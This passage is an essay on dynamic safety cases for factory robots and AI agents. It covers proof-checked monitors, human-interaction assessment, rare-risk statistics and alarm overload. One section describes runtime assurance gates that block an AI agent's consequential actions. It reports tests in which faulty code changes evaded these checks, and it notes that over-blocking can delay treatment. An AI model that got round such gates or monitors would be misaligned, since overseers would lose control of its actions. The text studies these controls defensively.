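The proofs cover every combination of readings and settings, while tests can cover only some. They show that the monitor always chooses a response its policy permits, that the robot continues normally only when the risk level is "safe", and that the monitor never chooses a harsher response than the policy requires. An additional violation, such as excessive force, can never lower the risk level. The proofs apply to the code that runs, so nobody has to show that a programmer correctly translated a verified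 design into code.

All of these guarantees assume that the sensor readings are correct, so the arm can hit someone while every proof remains valid. No proof about the monitor can rule this out, because the accuracy of a reading depends on the scanner, the lighting and whether a pallet is hiding the person. The factory needs separate evidence that the readings are accurate, such as tests with crouching and half-hidden people. It could also add an indicator for how often two different sensors disagree.

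The readings include the person's distance and the robot's speed, but not the person's speed, so a jogger and a walker at the same distance get the same response. *LeanSafeHRC* leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever installs the system.

The policy also permits an emergency stop at every risk level. That suits a fixed arm with good brakes but not a walking robot that falls over when it loses power. The monitor has not yet run with a physical robot or live sensors.

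### Rechecking assumptions about people

A sensor can measure a worker's speed more easily than it can detect whether the worker understands what the robot will do next. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that wrong assumptions about this understanding often lead to breakdowns. In their process, an assessor uses two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how design features help people anticipate events and stay in control in a range of scenarios. The results become claims in the safety case, along with the conditions under which they hold.

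An assessor might record that the remote assistant in Austin sees video from the car, gets a single question about the bus and its signals, and knows that Waymo times the answer. The assessor could then ask what the assistant expects the car to do after a "no", and how anyone would notice a mistake before the car moves. The claim that assistants answer correctly would apply only to that screen, question and workload.

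Post and colleagues repeat the process on a schedule and whenever there are signs that an assumption has failed. For example, a company could recheck the claim every six months, and immediately if two assistants gave different answers about the same video. The scheduled check is useful because people can adapt to a machine without triggering any alarm. But the process depends on the assessor choosing realistic scenarios, and an assessor who has never watched the work may choose the wrong ones.

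### Tying an AI agent's authority to evidence

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, a runtime assurance contract, for AI agents that carry out consequential tasks. The contract is a set of rules, called gates, that determine before each consequential action whether the agent may still take it. The gates check whether the action is within the agent's limits, the agent's information is current, its records are complete, the software is approved for the task, any earlier failure has been resolved, and a qualified person is available if the action needs review. If a gate fails or its result is unknown, the agent can't act.

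For example, an agent preparing a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines must first fetch a current list. It then needs approval from a clinician who can respond before the deadline. If the list changes after the clinician approves the order, the approval lapses.

The contract includes human capacity because naming a reviewer provides no protection if that person has no time to review. If each review takes three minutes, one clinician can handle 20 an hour. With 25 requests an hour, the queue grows by five, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. If the deadline is ten minutes, the agent has to hold the order or stop, and it may not treat the lack of an answer as approval. However, a clinician could keep up by approving orders without reading them, and a gate that checks only the queue would not detect this. Zabolotnii describes this gate as a minimum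 condition for human oversight.

The contract uses separate gates because a combined score can hide a serious problem. In one published example, software gives three warning signs weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and refuses an action when the total reaches 0.6, so no single warning sign can block an action. In Zabolotnii's tests on proposed changes to computer code, this scoring rule allowed 56 of 63 changes it should have blocked, while the gates allowed none. The scoring rule worked equally well with a much lower threshold, so the advantage comes from letting any one serious warning block the action.

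The gates did worse on cases that another company's AI model wrote without seeing the gates. They allowed 35 of 79 faulty changes, including 16 of the 62 that their detectors should have been able to catch. The scoring rule with the low threshold allowed exactly the same cases. Neither way of combining warnings helps when no detector produces a warning. All the tests used artificial cases, so they provide no evidence yet that the contracts make deployed agents safer.

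Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Zabolotnii acknowledges that blocking an action may delay a patient's treatment. Waymo's cars similarly obstructed junctions while they waited for remote assistants.

### Hazards that no indicator covers

The most serious objection to dynamic safety cases is that engineers can attach an indicator only to something they have thought of, as the missing detectors illustrate. Staff at the warehouse where a robot drove off some stairs could have counted collisions and emergency stops for years without learning that a label on a rack was out of date. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism, that systems that monitor a safety case need triggers chosen in advance and don't handle changes in context.

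Ratiu and colleagues accept that perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient, and propose further indicators that monitor the first set. One is triggered when an accident happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator, and another when a response fails to prevent further breaches. Both would reveal a gap in the monitoring, but the first would do so only after an accident that might have hurt someone. Near misses can reveal the gap earlier if workers report them, so a factory should make reporting easy and avoid punishing workers who report.

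### Rare accidents

Serious accidents are too rare to provide much data. The safety case in the worked example includes an estimate that the arm will touch somebody once every 1,000 shifts. Showing with 95% confidence that contact is no more frequent than this would take about 3,000 shifts without any contact, or roughly four years at two shifts a day. Pooling data from 20 cells would cut this to about 11 weeks, but only if people behave similarly around all of them, which the study by Bajrami and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

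Denney and Pai agree that calculations about rare events raise legitimate concerns. They therefore measure safeguards and warning signs, and compare the current risk with the approved level instead of relying on its absolute value. This helps a great deal, because a warning sign such as a fast approach happens every few shifts. But part of the uncertainty now lies in how well the warning sign predicts harm. If a new program makes the arm reach towards the aisle more often, contact could become much more likely even if people walk no faster.

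### Updates that outrun review

A factory with many indicators may also have more alarms than its engineers can investigate. Suppose it has 20 cells with 40 indicators each, and each indicator has a 3% chance of a false alarm every 25 shifts. On average, that produces 24 false alarms every 25 shifts. If each takes four hours to investigate, they occupy one engineer almost full-time, not counting any work on real problems. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, who reviewed methods for maintaining safety cases, report that companies still update the cases by hand, which is expensive and prone to error.

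Proponents have several replies. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period. This would reduce false alarms but should not delay the response to an immediate danger. Ratiu and colleagues would add an indicator that shows when new breaches arrive before anyone has finished analysing the old ones. The operator would then have to take emergency measures.

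*Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) divides the safety argument into modules that match the machine's functions, such as detecting obstacles. When factory robots rearrange these functions among themselves, software assembles a new safety case from modules that engineers wrote in advance. This avoids repeating every check, which would take too long. But the method assumes that the argument for each basic function stays valid, so it would not help if workers changed how they behave around the robots.

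### Who approves the changed argument

Even with faster software, someone still has to decide who may accept a new claim. Adler and Feth point out that machine-readable safety arguments conflict with traditional standards in industrial automation, where companies normally rely on dedicated protective devices that evaluate their data in a fixed way. An assessor's approval of one set of protective distances does not cover other distances the software might choose later.

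A reasonable approach is to let software or a shift supervisor make the machine more cautious within engineer-approved limits, but to require a new review before anyone relaxes a limit. Zabolotnii's contracts are similarly asymmetric, since low confidence can reduce an agent's freedom but high confidence can't remove a check. The limits on added caution still need thought, because a sudden stop or a long wait can be dangerous too.

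The reviewer also needs to compare each revision with the risk level that the regulator originally approved, as Denney and Pai do. If four successive revisions each increase the risk by 20%, each may look minor next to the one before, but together they more than double the risk. Denney and colleagues would stop operation if the estimated risk exceeded the maximum allowed. If the risk rose but stayed below that maximum, they would let the operator either improve the safeguards or accept the extra risk.

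If the factory accepted more risk from the arm beside the time clock, it would gain production but its workers would bear the possible injuries, so the production manager should not be the one who approves the change. Herd and Heinemann expect regulators to prefer periodic summaries and a record of each decision over a live stream of data. An inspector could then check who relaxed the limit and on what evidence, but only after the workers had been working beside the faster arm.
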